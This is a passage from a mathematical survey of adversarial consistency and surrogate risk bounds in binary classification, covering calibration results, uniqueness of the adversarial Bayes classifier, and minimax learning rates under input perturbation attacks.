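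The ordinary sigmoid is not convex, but it still fails the criterion because $\phi(a)+\phi(-a)=1$ at every $a$. Shifting the curve to the right by any positive amount satisfies the criterion, because it raises the penalty at 0 and leaves the penalties for very large positive and negative scores almost unchanged.

To prove that the criterion is sufficient, Frank and Niles-Weed use an attacker who commits to one way of altering the data, as in the minimax theorem for adversarial risk, but who aims to raise the surrogate loss. Along a minimising sequence $f_n$, two things happen:

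1. On the altered data, the ordinary surrogate risk of $f_n$ tends to its minimum.
2. The committed attack becomes almost as damaging to $f_n$ as the attacker's best response.

The criterion implies a third fact, that for some $c>0$, any score between $-c$ and $c$ has an expected loss given $\eta$ that exceeds the minimum by at least a fixed amount, whatever $\eta$ is. For the $\rho$-margin loss, we can take $c=\rho/2$, and the excess is at least 1/4. By the first fact, the share of the altered data on which $f_n$ scores between $-c$ and $c$ then tends to zero.

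Suppose the attacker's best response to $f_n$ makes it misclassify a positive example. The example's worst penalty is then at least $\phi(0)$. By the second fact, its penalty at the point chosen by the committed attack is usually almost as high, so its score there is at most $c$. Scores between $-c$ and $c$ are rare, so this score is usually below $-c$, and $f_n$ also misclassifies the example after the committed attack. The adversarial risk therefore tends to the ordinary error rate on the data altered by the committed attack. That rate tends to the Bayes error for the altered data, which is at most the lowest adversarial risk.

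The third fact does not hold for a convex loss. Positive and negative scores can both shrink to 0, where the penalty for an error is almost the same as the penalty for a correct answer.

### Claims and corrections from 2020 to 2023

In *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) studied linear classifiers whose weight vector has length 1. An attacker who can move inputs by a Euclidean distance of up to $r$ can lower the margin of such a classifier by $r$, so an example counts as an error when its margin is $r$ or less. They proved that no convex loss is calibrated for this error count. When the two labels are almost equally likely, minimizing a convex loss pushes scores toward 0, where the attacker can change the prediction.

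They also characterised the bounded losses that are calibrated for linear scores, subject to some conditions on their shape. With inputs of length at most 1, the requirement is

$$\phi(r)+\phi(-r)>\phi(a)+\phi(-a)\quad\text{for every } a \text{ with } r<a\le 1.$$

The ramp loss, which falls linearly from 1 at margin −1 to 0 at margin 1, passes if we shift it right by between $1-r$ and $1+r$. The acceptable shifts depend on the radius $r$, whereas Frank and Niles-Weed's criterion does not involve $r$. In an illustration at $r=0.1$, the best linear classifier under a shifted ramp loss left 1.2% of examples within $r$ of the boundary, compared with 10.4% for the best one under a shifted hinge loss. The hinge classifier made fewer errors without an attacker, however.

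The original paper also stated that calibration implies consistency. Awasthi and colleagues refuted this with a counterexample, and Bao and colleagues withdrew the statement in a corrigendum. They also replaced their definition of calibration, which had compared the penalty at an input with the lowest penalty over all inputs rather than the lowest at that input. The main results still hold with some changes. For example, the corrigendum changed the condition on the shift of the ramp loss, which the original paper had allowed to be anything between 0 and 2.

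Attacks only partly explain the gap between calibration and consistency for linear models. One weight vector determines the score of every input, so we cannot choose scores separately even without an attack. Awasthi and colleagues showed that convex losses are not calibrated for restricted families such as generalised linear models and neural networks with one hidden layer, even when training uses the worst case over the ball. *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) proved that convex losses at the unaltered input are also not calibrated under a weaker definition of calibration, including for the family of all measurable functions.

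Awasthi and colleagues go further in their abstract, claiming that no continuous surrogate loss is consistent under attack without assumptions on the distribution. This claim is too broad if it includes worst-case losses over all measurable functions, because Frank and Niles-Weed later proved that the $\rho$-margin loss, which is continuous, is consistent in that setting. Bao and colleagues describe the negative result as one about margin-based losses, which depend only on the score of the unaltered input. The earlier example with inputs on $[0,1]$ and $[2,3]$ shows why these losses are not consistent over all measurable functions. They never depend on the scores in the gap, so they cannot favour a boundary at 1.5 over one at 1.1.

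Meunier and colleagues objected that Bao and colleagues and Awasthi and colleagues counted a score of exactly 0 as wrong for both labels. Suppose there is a single input whose label is a fair coin flip. The score 0 minimises every convex loss there, but under this convention its error rate is 1 instead of 1/2. Convex losses would then be inconsistent even without an attacker, contrary to the classical theory. The negative result for convex losses does not depend on this convention, because the scores in the ball counterexample are never 0.

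Meunier and colleagues studied calibration under attack over all measurable functions. They showed that a continuous, non-increasing loss that is calibrated without an attacker and strictly decreasing near 0 is also calibrated under attack exactly when a score of 0 does not minimise the expected loss at an input where both labels are equally likely. Frank and Niles-Weed later proved that the same condition determines consistency. Calibration and consistency are therefore equivalent for worst-case losses of this kind over all measurable functions, though showing this required the minimax argument.

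In 2022, Meunier and colleagues conjectured that shifted versions of losses like the sigmoid are consistent. They proved the weaker statement that a minimising sequence also minimises the error rate against the best attacker who moves first. The unshifted sigmoid also has this property, but it still fails on the ball example. There, an attacker who moves first can do no better than leave the data alone, so every classifier, including $f_n$, has the optimal error rate of 1/2 against that attacker. Frank and Niles-Weed confirmed the conjecture in 2023.

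The criterion concerns all distributions at once, but a convex loss may still be consistent on a particular distribution. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* links this to whether the $r$-optimal classifier is essentially unique.

### What a non-convex loss costs

If the scores are linear in the parameters, a convex loss gives a convex adversarial surrogate risk, because a supremum of convex functions is convex. Every local minimum is then a global one. Neural networks don't have this guarantee with any loss, but a non-convex loss can create local minima that aren't global even in the simplest models.

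Suppose +1 has probability 0.6 at every input, and the model has one parameter, a constant score $b$, which an attacker can't change. The best prediction is +1, with an adversarial risk of 0.4. Under the $\rho$-margin loss with $\rho=1$, the surrogate risk is 1 at $b=0$, 0.4 at $b=1$ and 0.6 at $b=-1$. Gradient descent that starts at $b=-0.5$ settles at $b=-1$, where the adversarial risk is 0.6. Under the hinge loss, gradient descent from the same point reaches $b=1$, where the adversarial risk is 0.4.

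Every adversarially consistent loss has this problem for some label probability. The criterion that rules out the fragile sequences also guarantees a score $a$ for which $\phi(a)+\phi(-a) < 2\phi(0)$. When both labels are equally likely, $a$ and $-a$ therefore both have lower expected loss than 0, and by continuity this still holds when +1 is slightly likelier. A method that only ever reduces the risk, in small steps, cannot move from the negative score to the positive one, because it would have to pass through 0.

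A second drawback of the $\rho$-margin loss is that it is flat at negative margins. Let the inputs −1 and 1 have labels −1 and +1, let $r=0.5$, and let the score be $wx$. At $w=-1$, the lowest margin the attacker can produce is −1.5 for both examples. The $\rho$-margin loss is 1 there and does not change if $w$ moves slightly, so gradient descent leaves $w$ at −1. The hinge loss has a slope of −1.5 in $w$, and descent continues until $w=2$, where the worst-case loss is zero. The shifted sigmoid with shift 1 also has a slope, but it is only about −0.1 and shrinks exponentially as $w$ becomes more negative.

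A loss can be adversarially consistent without being flat at negative margins. The criterion only requires that, for some $a$, the loss falls more between 0 and $a$ than it rises between 0 and $-a$. For example, let $\phi(a)$ equal $1-a/10$ for negative margins, fall from 1 to 0 as the margin goes from 0 to 1, and stay at 0 after that. At $a=1$ the average of $\phi(a)$ and $\phi(-a)$ is 0.55, which is below $\phi(0)=1$, so this loss is adversarially consistent. Its slope at negative margins lets $w$ escape from −1, but the barrier between the two labels remains.

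Flat losses also hinder the attack algorithm used in training if it searches the ball by following the gradient of the loss. This problem is easier to fix. Since $\phi$ never increases with the margin, the point in the ball with the lowest margin also has the highest loss, so the algorithm can minimize the margin directly.

*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) develops smooth adversarial losses for multi-class classification, based on a family of losses that includes cross-entropy. In every setting tested, classifiers trained with these losses were more accurate than those trained with TRADES, a leading adversarial training method, both on unaltered inputs and under standard attacks.

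## When a convex loss is safe and how fast robust error falls

The counterexample to convex losses in the last section uses an unusual distribution, in which the label is a fair coin flip at every input. Most training uses convex losses, so it matters whether they also fail on more ordinary data. Frank shows in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* that the answer depends on whether the $r$-optimal classifier is unique in a suitable sense. A later paper bounds the adversarial risk that remains when training has almost minimised the surrogate risk.

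### Harmless and harmful disagreement

Requiring plain uniqueness is too strict, because $r$-optimal classifiers nearly always disagree somewhere. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* gives an example on the interval $[-1,1]$. Inputs between −1/4 and 1/4 are always negative and make up 10% of the data. All other inputs are positive.

At $r=0.15$ the constant classifier +1 is $r$-optimal, with an astuteness of 0.9. Any classifier that answers +1 outside $[-0.1,0.1]$ is also $r$-optimal. An attacker can't move a positive input into that interval, and every negative input is within 0.15 of a point outside it, where the answer is +1. The answers inside the interval therefore don't affect astuteness, even if they change at every rational number.

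Frank's definition ignores such differences. Suppose two $r$-optimal classifiers predict +1 on the regions $A$ and $B$. They are equivalent up to degeneracy if every region that contains $A\cap B$ and lies within $A\cup B$ also gives an $r$-optimal classifier. The $r$-optimal classifier is unique up to degeneracy if all $r$-optimal classifiers are equivalent in this sense.

The coin-flip distribution fails this test. Both constant classifiers are optimal, and their +1 regions are the empty set and the whole space, so every region lies between them. One such region is the whole space minus the centre of the ball. Its adversarial risk is 1, while the optimal risk is 1/2.

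Frank's theorem assumes that the inputs have a density and that the loss is consistent without an attacker. It covers the losses that fail the criterion of Frank and Niles-Weed, which include all convex ones and the unshifted sigmoid. Such a loss is adversarially consistent for a distribution if and only if the $r$-optimal classifier is unique up to degeneracy. For distributions with a density, there are two equivalent ways to check uniqueness:

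- Under every $r$-optimal classifier, the attacker succeeds on the same share of negative examples.
- Under some optimal attack, the altered inputs at which both labels are equally likely have total probability zero.

The hinge loss shows why the second condition matters. Let $\eta^*$ be the label probability after the attack. A score near 0 has an expected hinge loss of about 1, while the minimum is $1-|2\eta^*-1|$, so such a score is close to optimal only if $\eta^*$ is close to 1/2. Along a minimising sequence, scores can therefore stay near 0 only on inputs with $\eta^*$ near 1/2, and the probability of such inputs tends to zero if $\eta^*=1/2$ has probability zero.

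If $\eta^*=1/2$ has positive probability, a score of 0 adds no excess surrogate risk on a whole region. Frank's proof takes a region $\tilde A$ that lies between two $r$-optimal ones but is not itself $r$-optimal. Where $\eta^*=1/2$, it sets the score to $1/n$ inside $\tilde A$ and $-1/n$ outside. Elsewhere it uses scores that minimize the surrogate risk. As $n$ grows, the surrogate risk tends to its minimum, but the adversarial risk stays above its minimum.

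### Checking a distribution on the line

In one dimension there is a procedure for finding all $r$-optimal classifiers up to degeneracy. If the data have a density, every $r$-optimal classifier is equivalent to one whose boundary points are more than $2r$ apart. Suppose the answer switches from −1 to +1 at $a$. Moving $a$ slightly to the right exposes positive examples at $a+r$ and protects negative ones at $a-r$. At an optimum the two effects balance, so if the class densities $p_+$ and $p_-$ are continuous,

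$$p_+(a+r)=p_-(a-r).$$

A switch from +1 to −1 at $b$ has the mirror-image condition, $p_-(b+r)=p_+(b-r)$. In the examples below, these equations leave only a few candidate classifiers, and comparing their adversarial risks identifies the optimal ones.

For two equally likely Gaussian classes with the same variance, the only solution is the midpoint between the means, so the candidates are the classifier with its boundary there and the two constant classifiers. As in the earlier example with means −1 and 1, the midpoint classifier is optimal for radii up to half the distance between the means, and the constant classifiers are optimal at or above that radius. A convex loss is therefore safe below that radius, which is $r=1$ in the example.

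The hinge loss is not adversarially consistent when $r \ge 1$. For the score functions $f_n(x)=\sin(2\pi x/r)/n$, every input is within $r$ of points with positive scores and points with negative scores, so the adversarial risk is 1 for every $n$. But the adversarial hinge risk is $1+1/n$, which tends to its minimum of 1.

Other distributions behave differently:

| Distribution | Radii at which a convex loss is adversarially consistent |
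|---|---|
| Two equally likely Gaussians with equal variances | below half the distance between the means |
| Two equally likely Gaussians with equal means and different variances | all |
| Densities $p_-(x)=(1+x)/6$ and $p_+(x)=(1-x)/3$ on $[-1,1]$ | all except $\sqrt{3/2}-1\approx 0.22$ |
| Uniform on $[-1,1]$, with $\eta=1/4$ up to 0 and $3/4$ above | none above zero |

In the third row, the classifier with one boundary and the constant classifier +1 are equally good at the exceptional radius, and only there.

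In the fourth row, any threshold between $-r$ and $r$ is optimal for $r\le 1/3$. At $r=0.1$ they all have an adversarial risk of 0.325. Moving the threshold to the right within this range adds as many successful attacks on positive examples as it removes on negative ones, so the first condition for uniqueness fails. Under the best attack, 15% of the data end up between −0.1 and 0.1, where both labels are equally likely.

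Consider a sequence of score functions that are −1 to the left of that strip and +1 to the right, and that alternate between $1/n$ and $-1/n$ inside it on a scale that shrinks as $n$ grows. Their adversarial hinge risk tends to the minimum, 0.65, but their adversarial risk tends to 0.40. The Bayes classifier is unique here, and every label probability is 1/4 away from 1/2, so the problem isn't apparent from the unaltered data.

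Frank hopes that, for sufficiently regular distributions with a unique Bayes classifier, the $r$-optimal classifier is also unique when $r$ is small enough. This is an open problem, as is finding a general method to identify the equivalent classifiers in more than one dimension.

If the lowest adversarial risk is zero, as it is for $r$-separated data, every loss that is consistent without an attacker is also adversarially consistent, even when the data distribution has no density.

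A convex loss can fail on a training set, which has no density. In the last section's example, the inputs 0 and 1 have opposite labels and $r=0.6$. Let the score be −1 below 0.4, $1/n$ from 0.4 to 0.5, $-1/n$ from 0.5 to 0.6, and +1 above 0.6. As $n$ grows, the hinge risk tends to its minimum of 1, but the attacker succeeds on both examples, while a constant classifier gets only one wrong.

### From surrogate excess to adversarial excess

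Consistency describes what happens in the limit, as surrogate risk approaches its minimum. In practice, training stops with a surrogate risk somewhat above the minimum, and a surrogate risk bound limits how far the adversarial risk can then be above its own minimum. A score function's surrogate excess is its adversarial surrogate risk minus the lowest that any score function attains. Its adversarial excess is its adversarial risk minus the lowest possible, $1-A_r^*$.

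Without an attacker, such bounds are classical. For the hinge loss, the excess error rate over the Bayes classifier is at most the excess hinge loss. For the logistic loss, it is at most about the square root of twice the excess logistic loss, so an excess logistic loss of 0.01 allows an excess error rate of up to about 14%. In *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, Frank extends these results to the setting with an attacker and gives three bounds for different kinds of data.

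The simplest guarantee covers distributions whose lowest possible adversarial risk is zero. Whenever the attacker succeeds, the adversarial surrogate loss is at least $\phi(0)$, so the adversarial risk is at most the adversarial surrogate risk divided by $\phi(0)$. For the logistic loss, an adversarial surrogate risk of 0.01 guarantees an adversarial risk of at most about 0.0144.

The second bound allows noisy labels, as long as they are still clearly noisy in one direction after an attack. Suppose that under some attack that is optimal for the surrogate loss, $\eta^*$ always differs from 1/2 by at least $\alpha$. Write $C^*_\phi(\eta)$ for the lowest expected loss at an input with label probability $\eta$. If $C^*_\phi(1/2-\alpha)<\phi(0)$, then

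$$\text{adversarial excess}\;\le\;\frac{3+\sqrt5}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\phi(0)-C^*_\phi(1/2-\alpha)}\cdot\text{surrogate excess}.$$

For the hinge loss, $C^*_\phi(\eta)=2\min(\eta,1-\eta)$ and $\phi(0)=1$. With $\alpha=1/4$, the denominator is $1-0.5=0.5$ and the constant is $2.618/0.5\approx5.24$. If the surrogate excess is 0.01, the adversarial excess is therefore at most about 0.052.

| Loss | Assumed $\alpha$ | Constant | Adversarial excess allowed at surrogate excess 0.01 |
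|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 0.25 | 5.24 | 0.052 |
| Hinge | 0.05 | 26.2 | 0.26 |
| Logistic | 0.25 | 20.0 | 0.20 |
| $\rho$-margin | 0 | 5.24 | 0.052 |
| Shifted sigmoid, shift 1 | 0 | 11.3 | 0.11 |

The last two losses are adversarially consistent for all distributions, so their bounds need no assumption about the data. For convex losses the constant grows without limit as $\alpha$ shrinks to zero.

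A small gap between the classes can be enough to meet the condition. Suppose inputs are uniform over $[-1.1,-0.1]$ and $[0.1,1.1]$, with $\eta=1/4$ on the left and $3/4$ on the right. This is the fourth distribution in the earlier table with its two halves moved apart. For $r\le0.1$, an attacker who moves first gains nothing by changing the data, so $\alpha=1/4$. The lowest adversarial hinge risk is 0.5 and the lowest adversarial risk is 0.25. If training reaches an adversarial hinge risk of 0.51, Frank's bound implies that the adversarial risk is at most 0.302. Without it, we would know only that the adversarial risk is at most 0.51.

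The constant is not tight in this example. If the attacker can reach scores of both signs from an input, that input has an expected hinge loss of at least 1, which is at least 0.5 above the minimum, and an adversarial error of 1, which is 0.75 above the minimum. The ratio of excess error to excess loss is then at most 1.5. No other case has a higher ratio, so the true constant is 1.5 and the adversarial risk is at most 0.265.

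### The three cases in the proof

Like the consistency proof in the last section, this proof compares an attacker who commits to an optimal attack in advance with one who responds to the score function $f$. The committed attacker moves a positive example from $x$ to $x'$. The adversarial excess is the ordinary excess error of $f$ on the data altered by the committed attacker, plus the extra errors that the responding attacker causes. The surrogate excess splits in the same way.

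Let $\Delta=\phi(0)-C^*_\phi(1/2-\alpha)$, and choose a small positive score $\beta$.

1. The responding attacker gains nothing, because $f$ is wrong at $x'$ already or is right throughout the ball around $x$. Only the ordinary excess error remains, and the bound without an attacker covers it with the constant $1/\Delta$.
2. The responding attacker succeeds although $f(x')\ge\beta$. The loss then rises from at most $\phi(\beta)$ at $x'$ to at least $\phi(0)$ at the point this attacker chooses, so the surrogate excess includes at least $\phi(0)-\phi(\beta)$.
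3. The responding attacker succeeds and $f(x')$ is between 0 and $\beta$. The loss may hardly rise, as in the coin-flip counterexample. But a score this small is itself costly, because its expected loss is at least $\phi(\beta)$, and the minimum is at most $C^*_\phi(1/2-\alpha)$.

A larger $\beta$ strengthens the second case and weakens the third. With $\beta$ chosen so that $\phi(0)-\phi(\beta)=t\Delta$, the second case needs the constant $1/(t\Delta)$. The third needs $\big(1+\tfrac{1}{1-t}\big)/\Delta$, because the same surplus must cover both the extra errors and the ordinary ones. The two constants are equal at $t=(3-\sqrt5)/2\approx0.38$, which gives the factor $(3+\sqrt5)/2$.

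For the $\rho$-margin loss, a shorter argument gives a constant of 1. Its lowest expected loss is $\min(\eta,1-\eta)$, the same as the lowest error rate, so by the minimax theorems the adversarial risk and the surrogate risk have the same minimum. The loss is 1 whenever the attacker succeeds, so the adversarial risk never exceeds the surrogate risk. Subtracting the shared minimum from both shows that the excess adversarial risk never exceeds the excess surrogate risk.

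### When labels come close to even

Two equal-variance Gaussians satisfy the uniqueness condition for small $r$, but $\eta^*$ passes continuously through 1/2, so no positive $\alpha$ works. Frank's third bound covers such distributions. It depends on $H(t)$, the smallest concave function that is at least the probability of $|\eta^*-1/2|\le t$ under an optimal attack. For the hinge loss with surrogate excess $z$, it becomes

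$$\text{adversarial excess}\;\le\; z+6\sqrt{2e\,H(z/6)\,\ln\frac{1}{2H(z/6)}}$$

as long as $H(z/6)$ is below about 0.18. The right-hand side tends to zero with $z$ whenever the $r$-optimal classifier is unique up to degeneracy.

The bound proves convergence but is numerically weak. With means −1 and 1, standard deviation 1 and $r=0.5$, $H(t)$ is about $2.8t$ for small $t$. At $z=0.01$ the bound is about 2.1, which is useless because no risk exceeds 1. It guarantees an adversarial excess of at most 0.1 only once the hinge excess falls to about 0.00001.

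Part of this weakness is unavoidable. Suppose a score function is −1 below −0.24, +1 above 0.24, and tiny with rapidly alternating signs in between. Its adversarial hinge risk is 0.627, only 0.01 above the minimum of 0.617, but its adversarial risk is about 0.40, compared with an optimum of 0.31. Halving the width of the middle strip cuts the excess hinge risk to about a quarter but the excess adversarial risk only to about half, so no linear bound can hold for these data.

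The situation worsens as $r$ approaches half the distance between the means. The share of attacked data with $\eta^*$ within 0.01 of 1/2 rises from about 3% at $r=0.5$ to 16% at $r=0.9$.

To use any of these bounds, we need both the lowest possible surrogate risk and the achieved surrogate risk. For the hinge loss, the minimax theorems imply that the lowest surrogate risk is exactly twice the lowest adversarial risk. It is therefore $2m/n$ on a dataset where the largest matching in the conflict graph has $m$ edges. The achieved risk is harder to obtain because attack algorithms can underestimate it.

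*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* leaves open whether its constants and rates are the best possible. It is also unknown which properties of the original data guarantee that $\eta^*$ stays away from 1/2 after an attack, except when the lowest adversarial risk is zero. The uniform example on $[-1,1]$ shows that staying away from 1/2 before the attack is not enough. The bounds also don't give the number of training examples needed to reach a given surrogate excess.

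### Bounds for a restricted class of models

Frank's results compare a score function with the best of all measurable functions, but training searches only a limited class $\mathcal{H}$, such as linear functions or networks of a fixed size. Mohri, Zhong and their co-authors developed $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bounds for this case, and Zhong collected them in a doctoral thesis. The bounds limit how far a model's target risk exceeds the lowest in $\mathcal{H}$, given how far its surrogate risk exceeds the lowest in $\mathcal{H}$.

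The change of benchmark matters when the hypothesis class is too small to contain the $r$-optimal classifier. Suppose the positive and negative classes are equally likely and both Gaussian with mean 0, with standard deviations 1 and 2 respectively. At $r=0.5$, the $r$-optimal classifier predicts +1 between −2.35 and 2.35 and has an adversarial risk of 0.455. The best classifier with a single threshold has an adversarial risk of 0.478, so an $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bound for single thresholds can at best show that the trained classifier's adversarial risk approaches 0.478.

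The bounds also contain a minimisability gap for each loss, which is the lowest risk in the class minus the average over inputs of the lowest expected loss at each input separately. Overlapping balls can make this gap large under attack. In the example with inputs 0 and 1 and $r=0.6$, the gap for the adversarial risk is 1/2 even if $\mathcal{H}$ contains every function. The gap for the $\rho$-margin loss is also 1/2, so the two cancel. If the surrogate's gap is larger than the target's, the bound may not shrink to zero even when the surrogate's excess risk does.

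Zhong gives adversarial bounds of this kind for the $\rho$-margin loss, including for linear models and networks with one hidden layer. The bounds are stronger for data whose label probabilities stay away from 1/2. The thesis also proves that when training uses the worst case over the ball, no non-trivial bound for convex losses or the sigmoid can hold for all distributions. This result needs only mild assumptions, which most classes used in practice meet. Frank's bounds for convex losses do not conflict with it because they assume something about the distribution.

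Some of the thesis's multi-class bounds require the hypothesis class to be symmetric, meaning it treats the labels interchangeably, and complete, meaning the scores at any input can take every real value. Networks with bounded weights and inputs do not form a complete class. The thesis later extends its non-adversarial results to bounded classes for two families of multi-class losses, one of which includes cross-entropy.

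## Estimating how much data is needed and how much to smooth

The consistency theorems do not give the rate at which a rule improves with more data, and the bound derived earlier for pruned nearest neighbours does not account for properties that make one distribution easier to learn than another. In a 2026 preprint, Zhang and colleagues assume that the label probability varies smoothly and derive how fast the adversarial risk can then fall as the sample grows. Their result also shows how much a classifier should smooth, meaning how large a neighbourhood it should average over, for a given attack radius.

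### Ordinary errors plus fragile inputs

The preprint measures adversarial risk against the Bayes error rate. If $L_r(f)$ is the adversarial risk of a classifier $f$ and $g$ is the Bayes classifier, the excess is

$$\mathcal{E}_r(f)=L_r(f)-L_0(g).$$

The surrogate risk bounds in the last section measured excess over the lowest possible adversarial risk, rather than over the Bayes error rate. Even the $r$-optimal classifier can have an excess over the Bayes error rate. In the earlier example with two Gaussian classes and $r=0.5$, this excess is 0.15.

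At $r=0$ the excess is the ordinary excess error rate, $\mathcal{E}_0(f)$. Let $B_r(f)$ be the boundary susceptibility, the probability that an input lies within $r$ of a point that $f$ labels differently. For every classifier and every distribution,

$$\tfrac12\big[\mathcal{E}_0(f)+B_r(f)\big]\;\le\;\mathcal{E}_r(f)\;\le\;\mathcal{E}_0(f)+B_r(f).$$

The proof considers one input $x$ at a time. $\Delta$ denotes the distance between $\eta(x)$ and 1/2, so the Bayes classifier errs at $x$ with probability $1/2-\Delta$.

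- Suppose $f$ gives the same label throughout the ball around $x$. The attacker can't change anything, so the excess at $x$ is the ordinary one, which is 0 if $f$ agrees with the Bayes classifier and $2\Delta$ if it does not. The input adds nothing to $B_r$, so the excess equals the sum in brackets.
- Suppose $f$ gives both labels within the ball. The attacker knows the true label and can always reach a point with the other one, so the error is certain and the excess is $1-(1/2-\Delta)=1/2+\Delta$. The input adds 1 to $B_r$ and either 0 or $2\Delta$ to $\mathcal{E}_0$. Because $\Delta$ is at most 1/2, the excess is at most 1, and it is at least half of $1+2\Delta$.

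Averaging over the inputs gives the theorem. In the earlier example, where the label probability drops from 0.8 to 0.2 at the midpoint of $[0,1]$, the Bayes classifier has zero ordinary excess and, at $r=0.1$, a boundary susceptibility of 0.2. Its adversarial excess is 0.16, which lies between 0.1 and 0.2, as the theorem requires.

These bounds are looser than the exact split into ordinary errors and correct but fragile answers. They are more convenient, though, because for a given classifier $B_r$ doesn't depend on the labels. To bound $B_r$, we only need to know where the classifier's boundary runs and how much data lies near it.

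### What the theory assumes about the data

Any rate requires assumptions about the distribution. Zhang and colleagues use three, in the form that Audibert and Tsybakov (2007) used for ordinary classification in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*.

1. **Smoothness.** The exponent $\beta$ limits how abruptly the label probability changes. For $\beta\le1$, the values of $\eta$ at two points a distance $t$ apart differ by at most a constant times $t^\beta$. At $\beta=1$ this means a bounded slope, and smaller values allow steeper local changes. For $\beta>1$ the slope itself must also change gradually.
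2. **Margin.** The exponent $\alpha$ limits how many inputs have nearly even labels. The share of inputs with $\eta$ within $t$ of 1/2 must be at most a constant times $t^\alpha$, so a larger $\alpha$ means fewer close calls.
3. **Density.** The inputs fill a cube of side 1 in $d$ dimensions, and their density stays between two positive constants.

If inputs are uniform on $[0,1]$ and $\eta(x)=x$, the fraction of inputs with $\eta$ within $t$ of 1/2 is $2t$, so $\alpha=1$. The function $\eta(x)=\tfrac12+\tfrac14(2x-1)|2x-1|$ also crosses 1/2 at $x=1/2$ but is flat there, so the fraction is $2\sqrt t$ and $\alpha=1/2$.

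The density assumption rules out the separated classes for which the 1-nearest-neighbour rule is robust, because if inputs fill the cube and $\eta$ is continuous, $\eta$ must pass through 1/2 between the classes. The assumption also excludes data on a curve or sheet, such as the half-moons without noise, and probably most image datasets.

The margin condition is slightly stricter than Audibert and Tsybakov's original. Theirs leaves out inputs where both labels are equally likely, since either answer is equally good there. These inputs matter when there is an attacker, because if the learned boundary passes through a region of them, every input near the boundary is vulnerable.

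The rates also require $\alpha\beta\le d$ and $\alpha\min(1,\beta)\le1$. If the second condition fails, $\eta$ cannot cross 1/2 inside the cube. A constant classifier then has the best possible accuracy, and no attack affects it.

### The cost of estimation and the cost of attack

A plug-in classifier estimates $\eta$ from the data and predicts +1 where the estimate is at least 1/2. If the estimate is off by about $\delta$, the classifier can disagree with the Bayes classifier only where $\eta$ is within $\delta$ of 1/2. About a $\delta^\alpha$ share of inputs fall in this region, and disagreeing at any one of them raises the probability of error there by at most $2\delta$, so the ordinary excess risk is about $\delta^{1+\alpha}$.

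To find $\delta$, suppose the estimate averages over cells of side $h$, the bandwidth. Wide cells blur $\eta$ by up to about $h^\beta$. Narrow cells contain few training points, about $nh^d$, so label noise contributes an error of about $1/\sqrt{nh^d}$. The two are equal at $h=n^{-1/(2\beta+d)}$, which gives the ordinary excess

$$n^{-\beta(1+\alpha)/(2\beta+d)}.$$

Audibert and Tsybakov proved that no method improves on this rate for all distributions that satisfy the assumptions. They also refuted a conjecture that plug-in classifiers generally learn more slowly than those chosen to minimise training error.

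The preprint's classifier is of this type. It divides the cube into cells, fits a polynomial to the labels in each cell by least squares, and predicts +1 where the polynomial is at least 1/2. The argument above applies to its ordinary excess, but its boundary susceptibility also depends on the bandwidth.

In one dimension, each polynomial crosses 1/2 only a few times, so the number of boundary points is at most a multiple of the number of cells where a crossing is plausible. Those are the cells where $\eta$ comes within about $h^\beta$ of 1/2. By the margin condition they cover a share of about $h^{\alpha\beta}$ of the line, so there are about $h^{\alpha\beta-1}$ of them. Each boundary point makes inputs fragile over a length of $2r$, and the boundary susceptibility is therefore about

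$$r\,h^{\alpha\beta-1}.$$

If $\alpha\beta<1$, this grows as the cells get smaller. A classifier with fine cells follows every small fluctuation of $\eta$ around 1/2 and gives the attacker more boundaries to exploit. Setting this cost equal to the blurring cost $h^{\beta(1+\alpha)}$ gives $h=r^{1/(\beta+1)}$. The recommended bandwidth is the larger of this and the ordinary one:

$$h\;\approx\;\max\big\{n^{-1/(2\beta+d)},\;r^{1/(\beta+1)}\big\}.$$

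With this choice, the excess over the Bayes error rate is at most a constant times

$$n^{-\beta(1+\alpha)/(2\beta+d)}+\psi(r),$$

where the attack term $\psi(r)$ has three regimes:

| Condition | Attack term $\psi(r)$ | Reduction when $r$ falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha\beta<1$ | $r^{\beta(1+\alpha)/(\beta+1)}$ | 32-fold for $\beta=1$, $\alpha=1/2$ |
| $\alpha\beta=1$ and $\beta>1$ | $r\ln(e/r)$ | 55-fold |
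| $\alpha\beta>1$, or $\alpha\beta=1$ and $\beta\le1$ | $r$ | 100-fold |

This is the minimax rate, which means that no learning rule has a smaller worst-case excess over these distributions, except by a constant factor.

When the label probability is smoother in some directions than in others, the statistical term depends on the harmonic mean of the smoothness values, while the attack term depends only on the smallest. With two features of smoothness 1/2 and $\alpha=1/2$, the terms are $n^{-1/4}$ and $r^{1/2}$. Raising the smoothness of the second feature to 2 shrinks the statistical term to $n^{-1/3}$ but leaves the attack term at $r^{1/2}$, because the attacker can still move inputs along the rough direction.

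### Erase or retain

The attack term remains even if the learner knows the distribution exactly. Suppose an interval on the line has one stretch of length $h$ where $\eta$ is above 1/2 by about $h^\beta$, and another where it is below 1/2 by the same amount. A classifier has two options there.

- It can *erase* the change by giving the whole interval one label. It is then wrong on one of the stretches, and its ordinary excess is about $h\times h^\beta=h^{\beta+1}$.
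- It can *retain* the change by using both labels. There is then a boundary inside the interval, and inputs are fragile over a length proportional to $r$.

Each interval therefore adds a loss of at least about the smaller of $h^{\beta+1}$ and $r$. The two are equal at $h=r^{1/(\beta+1)}$, the same scale as the recommended bandwidth. At this $h$, the margin condition allows about $h^{\alpha\beta-1}$ intervals, and multiplying by $r$ gives the attack term of the first regime.

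If $\alpha\beta>1$, the margin condition rules out many small intervals, and the loss comes from a single point where the label probability crosses 1/2, so it is proportional to $r$. In the borderline case with $\beta>1$, Zhang and colleagues construct a label probability that oscillates around 1/2 ever faster as $x$ approaches 0. Each halving of the distance to 0 brings another crossing, which adds about $r$ to the loss, until the crossings are so close together that erasing them adds less to the loss than keeping them. The number of crossings worth keeping is proportional to $\ln(e/r)$, which explains the logarithm.

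### A worked example

Take one dimension with $\beta=1$ and $\alpha=1/2$, a sample of 10,000 and an attack radius of 0.01. With all constants set to 1, the two terms are

$$n^{-1/2}=0.01\qquad\text{and}\qquad r^{3/4}\approx0.032.$$

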